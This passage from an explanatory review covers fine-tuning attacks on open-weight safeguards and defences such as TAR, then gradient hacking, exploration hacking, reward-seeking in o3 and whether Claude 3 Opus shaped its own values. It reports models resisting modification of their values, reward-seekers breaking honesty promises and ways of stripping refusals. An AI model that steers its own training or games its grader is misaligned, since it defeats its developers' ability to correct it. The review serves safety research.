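The protection has limits. The 10,000 steps took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which many attackers could afford, although good training data may be harder to get. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone puts in its prompt. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood attacks that combined fine-tuning with information in the prompt.

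Filtering also seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies such as toxicity. This may be because a specialised fact can occur in only a few documents, whereas a general tendency can come from many parts of the data. O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to manipulate, perhaps because a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that removing discussion of AI helped less than adding examples of AI behaving well.

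### Training against harmful fine-tuning

A more direct approach is to reverse the aim of MAML and look for weights from which harmful fine-tuning works badly. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) proposed this as "task blocking" in *Self-Destructing Models*. The goal is a model so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would do better to start from scratch, but still easy to adapt to other tasks. In a small experiment, they largely prevented a BERT-style language model from learning to identify a person's gender from text, without harming its ability to identify the person's profession.

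Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama 3 8B. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. In each round, it simulates several attacks, each of which fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, and then changes the original weights to minimise

λ₁ × average of L_safe(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_keep(θ)

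Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and L_safe is low if the attacked model is still safe. L_keep is low if the original model still predicts harmless text well and its internal activity on that text has changed little. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between these two aims. Like first-order MAML, the method saves computation by ignoring how a change in θ would affect the updates made during the attack.

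The choice of L_safe mattered. Henderson and colleagues had tried to maximize the attacker's loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues did this, the model learned to make the loss rise sharply for the first few steps of an attack, and then the attacker recovered. They got better results by rewarding the attacked model for uncertainty about the next word, which eventually worked at every step of the simulated attacks.

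They tested the method against up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Dangerous knowledge after attack, best earlier method | Dangerous knowledge after attack, TAR | Other knowledge, no defence | Other knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
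| Chemistry | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

With TAR, the model's accuracy on the targeted subjects stayed close to guessing after most attacks, but its accuracy on unrelated subjects fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, 63.9% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

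The defence was also weaker against attacks that differed from those in training, including some that used low-rank adapters or unusual learning rates. The two-weight model shows why this can happen. Suppose an attacker wants to move the slope from 1 to 2 in one step, and the defender expects a learning rate of 0.5. The best defence is then the unbalanced version (2, 0.5), because the attacker overshoots and ends with a loss of about 0.95, compared with 0.03 for the balanced version. But if the attacker uses a learning rate of 0.1, the unbalanced version makes the attack more effective, with a loss of 0.16 compared with 0.31 for the balanced one.

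Later evaluations have raised doubts about these methods. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, caution against relying too heavily on them in their current state. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal, since people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity, which takes far fewer resources.

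By 2026, safeguards for open-weight models could withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, up from a few, but only for some kinds of knowledge. None of the methods described here has protected refusals or values as well. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* adds that capable AI models could help an attacker with the engineering. Tamper resistance would then mostly make attacks harder.

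### Durability and correction

An update that removes a useful refusal and one that corrects a mistaken refusal can be almost the same change to the weights, and gradient descent does not depend on the purpose of either. If earlier training makes all refusals hard to change, it protects the mistaken ones too. Protecting only the useful ones would require the model to represent the two kinds separately enough that training can change one without changing the other.

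Lu and colleagues found some direct evidence of this problem. They also measured refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful, which a developer would want to reduce. During DPO, the safety copy's refusal rate on these requests fell by 13.5 points less than the web copy's, compared with 11.3 points less on toxic requests. So the safety window preserved the unwanted refusals at least as well as the wanted ones. A separate classifier detected at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. In Pythia, however, both copies refused such harmless requests equally often after DPO, so this problem may be avoidable.

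The evidence on documents is more encouraging, though indirect. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI started out worse than the ordinary model but chose misaligned actions less often after post-training. The documents had not made bad behaviour harder to correct, and may have made it easier for post-training to target. But a developer who chose the wrong values for the good examples would want to change those values later, and no one tested whether that would be just as easy.

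Filtering has a milder version of the problem. If a filter removes too much biology from the training data, the model will be slow to learn it from fine-tuning, but it can still use biology information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies could therefore give trusted users access to a database that others can't see.

A model trained with TAR to make some updates fail may also respond badly to legitimate ones. Henderson and colleagues made easy adaptation to harmless tasks part of their goal, but Tamirisa and colleagues' main tests measured the model's knowledge and conversational ability before the attacks, not how well it could still learn. For an open-weight release, a developer can limit this risk by keeping an unprotected copy, correcting that copy, and repeating the protective training on it. Users who want to fix a fault in the released version can't do this because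 they don't have the unprotected copy.

Few experiments measure both how easily a model unlearns faults and how well it keeps wanted behavior. A fuller test would give a prepared model and an ordinary one the same fault, such as refusing harmless medical questions, and count how many examples each needs to unlearn it. It would then count how many examples it takes to remove a refusal that the developer wants to keep. Compared with the ordinary model, good preparation would raise the second number much more than the first.

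## Whether a model could steer its own training

Developers choose the data and methods that prepare a model's weights for later updates. More speculatively, a model could prepare its own weights by behaving in ways that change how training affects it, which researchers call gradient hacking. No one seems to have demonstrated this in an ordinary training run, but models can influence their own training unintentionally, especially in reinforcement learning.

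### What gradient hacking means

*Gradient hacking* (Hubinger, 2019) is about deceptively aligned models, which have an objective of their own and perform well in training only because this serves that objective. Hubinger defined gradient hacking as such a model purposefully acting to make gradient descent update it in a particular way, such as one that leaves its objective unchanged.

The way a model computes its answers already affects its updates, because the gradient depends on how its outputs would change if its weights were slightly different. A model would therefore not need access to its own weights to influence its training. Whether it could exploit this on purpose, and for how long, is disputed.

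*Gradient hacking: definitions and examples* (Ngo, 2022) defines the term more broadly. Under this definition, a model has information about the possible course of its training that the training algorithm doesn't take into account, and it uses this information to influence its training in the medium term, even if the effects eventually disappear. Ngo later renamed this broad idea "credit hacking" and divided it into exploration hacking and gradient hacking. In exploration hacking, a model's choice of what to try influences which behaviours reinforcement learning strengthens. "Gradient hacking" now refers only to influence through gradient descent itself.

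Ngo also doubts that the category is natural. Suppose a model knows that a harmful action would earn a high reward but never tries it, because it has learned to be obedient. This meets the broad definition, even though the model is only following a learned goal that its developer wants it to have.

### Influence with and without an aim

It helps to separate deliberate steering from two kinds of influence that involve no aim.

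| Kind of influence | Why updates turn out as they do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited bias | Earlier training shaped the gradients | A model learns more from statements with a tag that was reliable before |
| Self-protecting trait | The trait happens to make its own removal slower | A behaviour that depends on weights with very small gradients |
| Deliberate steering | The model acts on a belief about how training will change it | The deceptive model that Hubinger describes |

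Changing the model's beliefs about its training would help distinguish deliberate steering from an inherited bias or a self-protecting trait, because only deliberate steering should change much with those beliefs.

The two-weight model, which predicts a line with slope uv, can illustrate a self-protecting trait. Suppose the target slope is 2 and the learning rate is 0.1. One version starts at (0, 1) and another at (0.01, 0.01), so both slopes start at or near zero. The first reaches a slope of 1 after five steps, but the second takes 27, because each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight and both of its weights start tiny. A third version, starting at exactly (0, 0), would never move. None of these models represents a goal, but the second and third keep their old behaviour much longer than the first.

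In a comment on Hubinger's post, a reader describes trying to build something similar in a digit classifier. The network was meant to misread one digit as another, such as a 3 as an 8, while having gradients of zero on pictures of those digits, so that ordinary fine-tuning could barely change the error. Fine-tuning still corrected it. The commenter had not tried very hard, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that small gradients are a fragile protection against further training.

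### Why supervised training is hard to steer

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post by the AI safety company Conjecture, makes the main case against deliberate steering. It concerns supervised training on examples drawn at random from a fixed set, which includes ordinary pretraining.

Suppose part of a network interferes with the training objective and adds c × h to the loss, where c is a weight that controls the strength of the interference and h is positive. The gradient with respect to c is then h, so each step of gradient descent lowers c by ηh, where η is the learning rate. This requires no mechanism for detecting the interference or its purpose. The same step also changes the weights that feed into this part of the network, carry its output elsewhere, and respond to that output, and any of these changes can reduce the interference.

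Hubinger suggested that a model might protect its objective by performing much worse if the objective changed. Conjecture replies that the gradient measures only the slope at the current weights, so a large loss at nearby weights doesn't affect it. The loss would rise after the update, and later updates would remove whatever caused the rise. Bargaining over time would also fail, because plain gradient descent keeps no record of earlier losses and doesn't account for future ones.

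Ngo also doubts that a model could create a lasting local optimum, where every small change to the weights makes the loss worse. Networks have so many weights that some small change can nearly always lower the loss. But he thinks temporary steering might be possible. If the decision to steer comes from general reasoning and knowledge that the model needs for other tasks, the weights behind it may change slowly. The weights that the model is trying to influence could then change a lot before training removes the decision to steer.

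Real training also differs from the ideal in Conjecture's argument. Developers limit the size of very large gradients, average over batches of examples, and use algorithms with momentum, such as Adam. Training can be slow where the loss surface is nearly flat, as it was for the two-weight model near (0, 0). Conjecture accepts that interference in such a region might last for a whole training run, but expects that developers could detect most of these conditions without understanding the network in detail. Its view rests partly on failed attempts to build toy gradient hackers by hand, and those failures could reflect a lack of ingenuity as well as the difficulty of the problem.

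The other part of the argument is that, in supervised training, a model's answer to one example has no effect on which example comes next. Even if a model had a goal for its own training, it could not arrange to see more of the examples that would further that goal.

### Where the training loss is silent

The tag experiment on implicit meta-learning is an example of inherited bias, so it does not contradict this argument. Earlier training taught the model to learn more from one source than another, but nothing suggests that the model represented its own training or preferred one outcome.

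However, the experiment reveals a limit to the argument, because the bias barely affected the training loss. Gradient descent removes what raises the training loss, but it puts no direct pressure on a bias in how the model generalises if that bias doesn't affect the loss.

A model's existing dispositions can therefore affect what it learns without interfering with the training objective. If a model could deliberately steer its supervised training, steering of this kind would be the hardest for gradient descent to correct. But the model would need to know how its internal computations affect what an update generalises to, and use that knowledge during training. The tag experiment provides no evidence that models can do either.

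### The comparison with selfish genes

In biology, some genes influence their own transmission at the expense of the whole organism. Most animals carry two versions of each gene and pass either one to an offspring with equal probability. Some versions, called meiotic drivers, get into far more than half of the eggs or sperm.

Suppose a driver reaches 95% of its carriers' offspring, but its carriers have 40% fewer offspring than other animals. While the driver is rare, its numbers change each generation by a factor of about

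2 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.14

It therefore spreads by 14% per generation even though it harms every animal that carries it. In Price's equation, the covariance between fitness and the trait is negative, but the transmission term outweighs it.

Gradient descent has no equivalent stage in which weights compete to be copied, and it doesn't have to wait for a mutation that suppresses a driver. Conjecture makes a related point about genetic algorithms, which evolve networks by mutation and selection. These algorithms need only find a change that helps overall, so a harmful component can survive alongside a useful one. Gradient hackers would probably appear more readily under them.

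The comparison with driving genes is more useful for reinforcement learning, where a model's answers enter the next round of training. A habit that makes itself more likely to appear in that round, or to get credit for a success, is somewhat like a driving gene. Because driving genes spread without a plan, the analogy supports the idea that self-protecting traits can arise by selection, but it gives no reason to expect a model to steer its training deliberately.

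### Why reinforcement learning is different

In supervised learning the data distribution is fixed, but in deep reinforcement learning it depends on the model's current policy, which is how it chooses actions. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that each update changes the states and rewards the model will encounter, so the training objective keeps shifting.

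A simple example shows how this lets a model's present habits affect its later ones. Suppose a model can solve a problem by method A or method B. Both earn a reward of 1, and all other answers earn 0. The model has one adjustable score for each option, and a higher score makes that option more likely. Supervised training uses fixed examples, half showing A and half showing B. Reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers and strengthens those that earn more than the average reward, which is 0.9 here.

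| | Method A | Method B | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Change in score, supervised training | −0.10η | +0.20η | −0.10η |
| Average change in score, reinforcement learning | +0.06η | +0.03η | −0.09η |

Supervised training moves the model towards an equal mix of A and B. Reinforcement learning makes A even more common relative to B, although both earn the same reward, because the model produces A more often and so training reinforces it more often.

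Rare habits may not be strengthened at all. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the update favours those that scored above the group's average. With eight answers in a group, a habit that appears in 1% of answers will be absent from about 92% of groups. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, their rewards contribute nothing to the update.

Exploration hacking would use this dependence deliberately, but the dependence needs no intention and can also amplify chance. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) let a small model, Qwen3.5-2B, rate its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the ratings as rewards. In half of the 60 runs, Zhong told the model in the question that this was a chance to shape itself. All the runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the trained models behaved differently.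 Some claimed human-like feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and others wrote strings of hyphenated nonsense.

If the model had been steering towards stable goals of its own, the runs should have ended up more alike. Their differences look more like small accidents of sampling that grew through feedback. Zhong describes the work as a toy project, and a model with two billion weights may have few stable goals to pursue. Still, the work shows that a model can control its reward without controlling the outcome.

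### Traits that spread alongside rewarded ones

Reinforcement learning can also spread traits that the reward doesn't measure. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this with Price's equation. Let s be a number for how strongly an answer shows a trait, and let ω be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average level of the trait then changes by

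ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ωΔs)

The ratio ω corresponds to fitness. If 20% of answers flatter the user, and an update makes those answers 1.2 times as likely on average, the covariance is 0.04 and the share rises to 24%. The second term is zero for any trait that depends only on the text, such as flattery, because the same answer is equally flattering whichever version of the model wrote it. The term can be nonzero for internal features, because an update may change how the model represents them.

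Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't explicitly target it but training makes it more or less common in this way. They compare this to a Soviet experiment in which foxes bred only for tameness also developed floppy ears and curled tails.

The first experiment used a table of probabilities in place of a language model. The table contained 512 prompts with 16 possible answers each. Every answer had a hidden quality that determined how often it earned a reward, and some answers also had a trait that did not affect reward. The trait spread when it was more common among high-quality answers and declined when it was more common among poor ones.

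In the second experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarding only correct answers. Where prompts included a suggested answer, it was correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then tested whether changing one wrong suggestion to another changed the model's answer. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. For models trained with suggestions that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no suggestions, changing the suggestion had almost no effect by the end of training.

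This case is less pure than the table of probabilities. The example question has four options, so a model that can't do the arithmetic would be right 25% of the time by guessing. Following suggestions that are right half the time would double that. The habit was therefore a direct way to earn reward during training, even though the reward was not defined in terms of it.

Soubki and colleagues also tracked 15 internal features of Qwen3.5-2B during training on school maths problems. They trained only the later layers so that the features, measured in layer 12, would keep the same meaning. Features that were initially more active in correct answers generally became more common, and those initially more active in wrong answers became less common. Most of the change happened within the first three to five of 20 steps, although accuracy kept improving after that.

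The equation matched the measured changes closely, with a correlation of 0.98 for the internal features. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Price's equation is an identity. Once the researchers know the probabilities before and after an update, the equation's result has to match the measured change, apart from sampling error. The agreement shows that they can estimate the terms from a manageable number of answers. The equation doesn't predict what the next update will do, and Soubki and colleagues say that would need further assumptions.

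Van der Weij and colleagues address a similar problem in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), an Apollo Research paper written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They verified it across several training setups and models. If developers can identify which pressure is spreading an unwanted trait, they could change that pressure instead of only suppressing the trait afterwards.

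### Models that aim at the grader

Reward-seeking is one trait that might spread this way. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader, the process that scores its outputs, and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that only has habits that earn high rewards doesn't count as reward-seeking.

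Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves like one that follows its developer's intent whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model on synthetic documents to change its beliefs about the grader. They did not state the grader's preferences in the prompt because the model might disbelieve the statement or recognise a test.

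The researchers trained two copies of each model on opposite sets of documents. In one set, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the alternative, and in the other set these preferences were reversed. The documents covered both preferences because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that users share it, and adopt the style for their sake. The difference between the copies showed whose preference the model tended to follow. The researchers made the same comparison with OpenAI's leadership and with fictional EU laws in place of users.

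They first tested the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which party each version had learned to please.

They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the preference for the grader grew during the run, while preferences between the other parties changed little. In another test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest and breaking it to complete a task.

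| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The belief about the grader multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 in the earlier version and about 68 in the later one. The 87% figure was close to the later version's rate before it read any documents, so the larger effect came from believing that the grader rewarded honesty. A reward-seeking model can therefore behave very honestly as long as it thinks the grader rewards honesty.

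Training on reward hacking had a similar effect. The grader's preferences shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version trained to reward hack.

These results may not apply to all models. The o3 versions had no safety training, and most of the tests involved code. The documents could also have favoured one party in a way the researchers did not notice. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The two models differ in many ways, so this failed replication doesn't show which part of o3's training mattered.

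*Physics of RL*, a post that presents a mathematical toy model, proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Attention to the grader can be reinforced on every kind of task, while a habit that suits one kind is reinforced only on that kind. In the toy model, even a very small initial tendency to seek reward can come to dominate if the training is diverse enough. Varied training made useful mutations more common in the evolutionary simulations, but in reinforcement learning it could favour a general strategy that the developer doesn't want.

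A model that seeks reward for its own sake may have no interest in how training changes it, so reward-seeking alone is not gradient hacking. But Højmark and colleagues also include models that seek approval for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. If such a model correctly predicts the grader's preferences, it earns the same reward as a model with the intended goals, so training has no direct way to penalise the difference. This would protect the model's goals without manipulating gradients. Further training might correct only its beliefs about what the grader wants.

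### Did Claude 3 Opus shape its own values?

The best-known claim that a model influenced its own training concerns Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released in 2024. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (Fiora Starlight, 2026) describes a hypothesis by a writer known as Janus that the model became unusually committed to doing good partly because it kept describing its own good motives during training.

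The proposed process is a feedback loop:

1. The model writes that it cares about doing good.
2. This text becomes part of its context and makes sincerely caring behaviour more likely in the rest of the answer.
3. The answer earns a high reward, and training strengthens the whole pattern, including the internal activity behind it.
4. The model writes such text more often, so there is more of it to reward.

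The evidence comes mostly from the model's writing. Claude 3 Opus often explains that its motives are good, both in ordinary conversation and in reasoning it has been told no one will read. When it reluctantly agreed to a harmful request in one experiment, its reasoning expressed distress, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reasoning in the same situation mostly cited its instructions. Starlight also points out that Anthropic trained Claude 3 Opus with largely the same written principles as some models that did not develop this character, so those principles alone don't explain the difference.

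Research on narrow fine-tuning makes the third step plausible. Starlight cites a model that learned to give 19th-century bird names and then produced other 19th-century anachronisms. Training on text that sounds sincerely caring could strengthen a broader caring character, much as training on insecure code can strengthen a harmful one.

Starlight adds an argument about the network's units. In a common design, a unit outputs zero when its total input is negative. The gradients for the weights leading into and out of that unit are then also zero, so a training step mainly changes the parts of the network that were active. If sincere motives were active when the model wrote a rewarded answer, training could strengthen them more than inactive deceptive motives that would have led to the same answer. This explains which weights can change, but doesn't show that the changes will help. An active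 bad motive would be strengthened in the same way, and many weights serve several motives at once.

In inoculation prompting, a prompt that brings out a trait reduces how much of that trait training adds. Text in which Claude 3 Opus describes its motives could have a different effect, because the model would have written the text itself, so training could strengthen its tendency to write it. Its good behaviour might then depend partly on first describing its motives, as inoculated traits can depend on the inoculation prompt.

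Even if the loop occurred, it was probably not deliberate. Janus thinks the model mostly did this intuitively under realistic training conditions. In one experiment, Claude 3 Opus sometimes acted to keep its values from being changed. Starlight counts this as gradient hacking but doubts that anything so strategic happened in the model's ordinary training. Without such intent, the loop is an inherited bias that reinforces itself, and it could amplify bad motives as easily as good ones.

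There are also simpler explanations. Anthropic's reward model, which scored answers during training, may have favoured declarations of good intent, so the model learned to make them. Starlight accepts that this is probably part of the explanation. The title of Oliver Daniels's *Character Training Induces Motivation Clarification* (2026) suggests a related one, that training a model to have a particular character also teaches it to explain its motives. The same training could also have produced the good values directly, without the two reinforcing each other. Chance is another possibility, since only one model developed this character and the self-rating experiment shows how far runs from the same starting point can diverge. Greater capability is a less likely explanation, because more capable Claude models did not behave the same way.

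These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | What an experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The declarations are only a rewarded style | Removing them changes the tone but not how the model acts in unfamiliar situations |
| Character training produced the style and the values separately | The values develop equally well in a copy trained without the declarations |
| The declarations helped to form the values | A copy trained without them, but with the same rewards for its actions, ends up with weaker values |
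| The model was steering deliberately | It makes more declarations when it believes that training will use them |

Researchers could run the first three tests on an open model, with several runs of each kind to allow for chance. The fourth could use the method of Højmark and colleagues, with two copies that hold opposite beliefs about which parts of their answers affect training. None of these tests would settle what happened to Claude 3 Opus. To find that out, Anthropic would have to examine its training records and any saved earlier versions of the model, to see whether the declarations became common before or after the model's values generalised.
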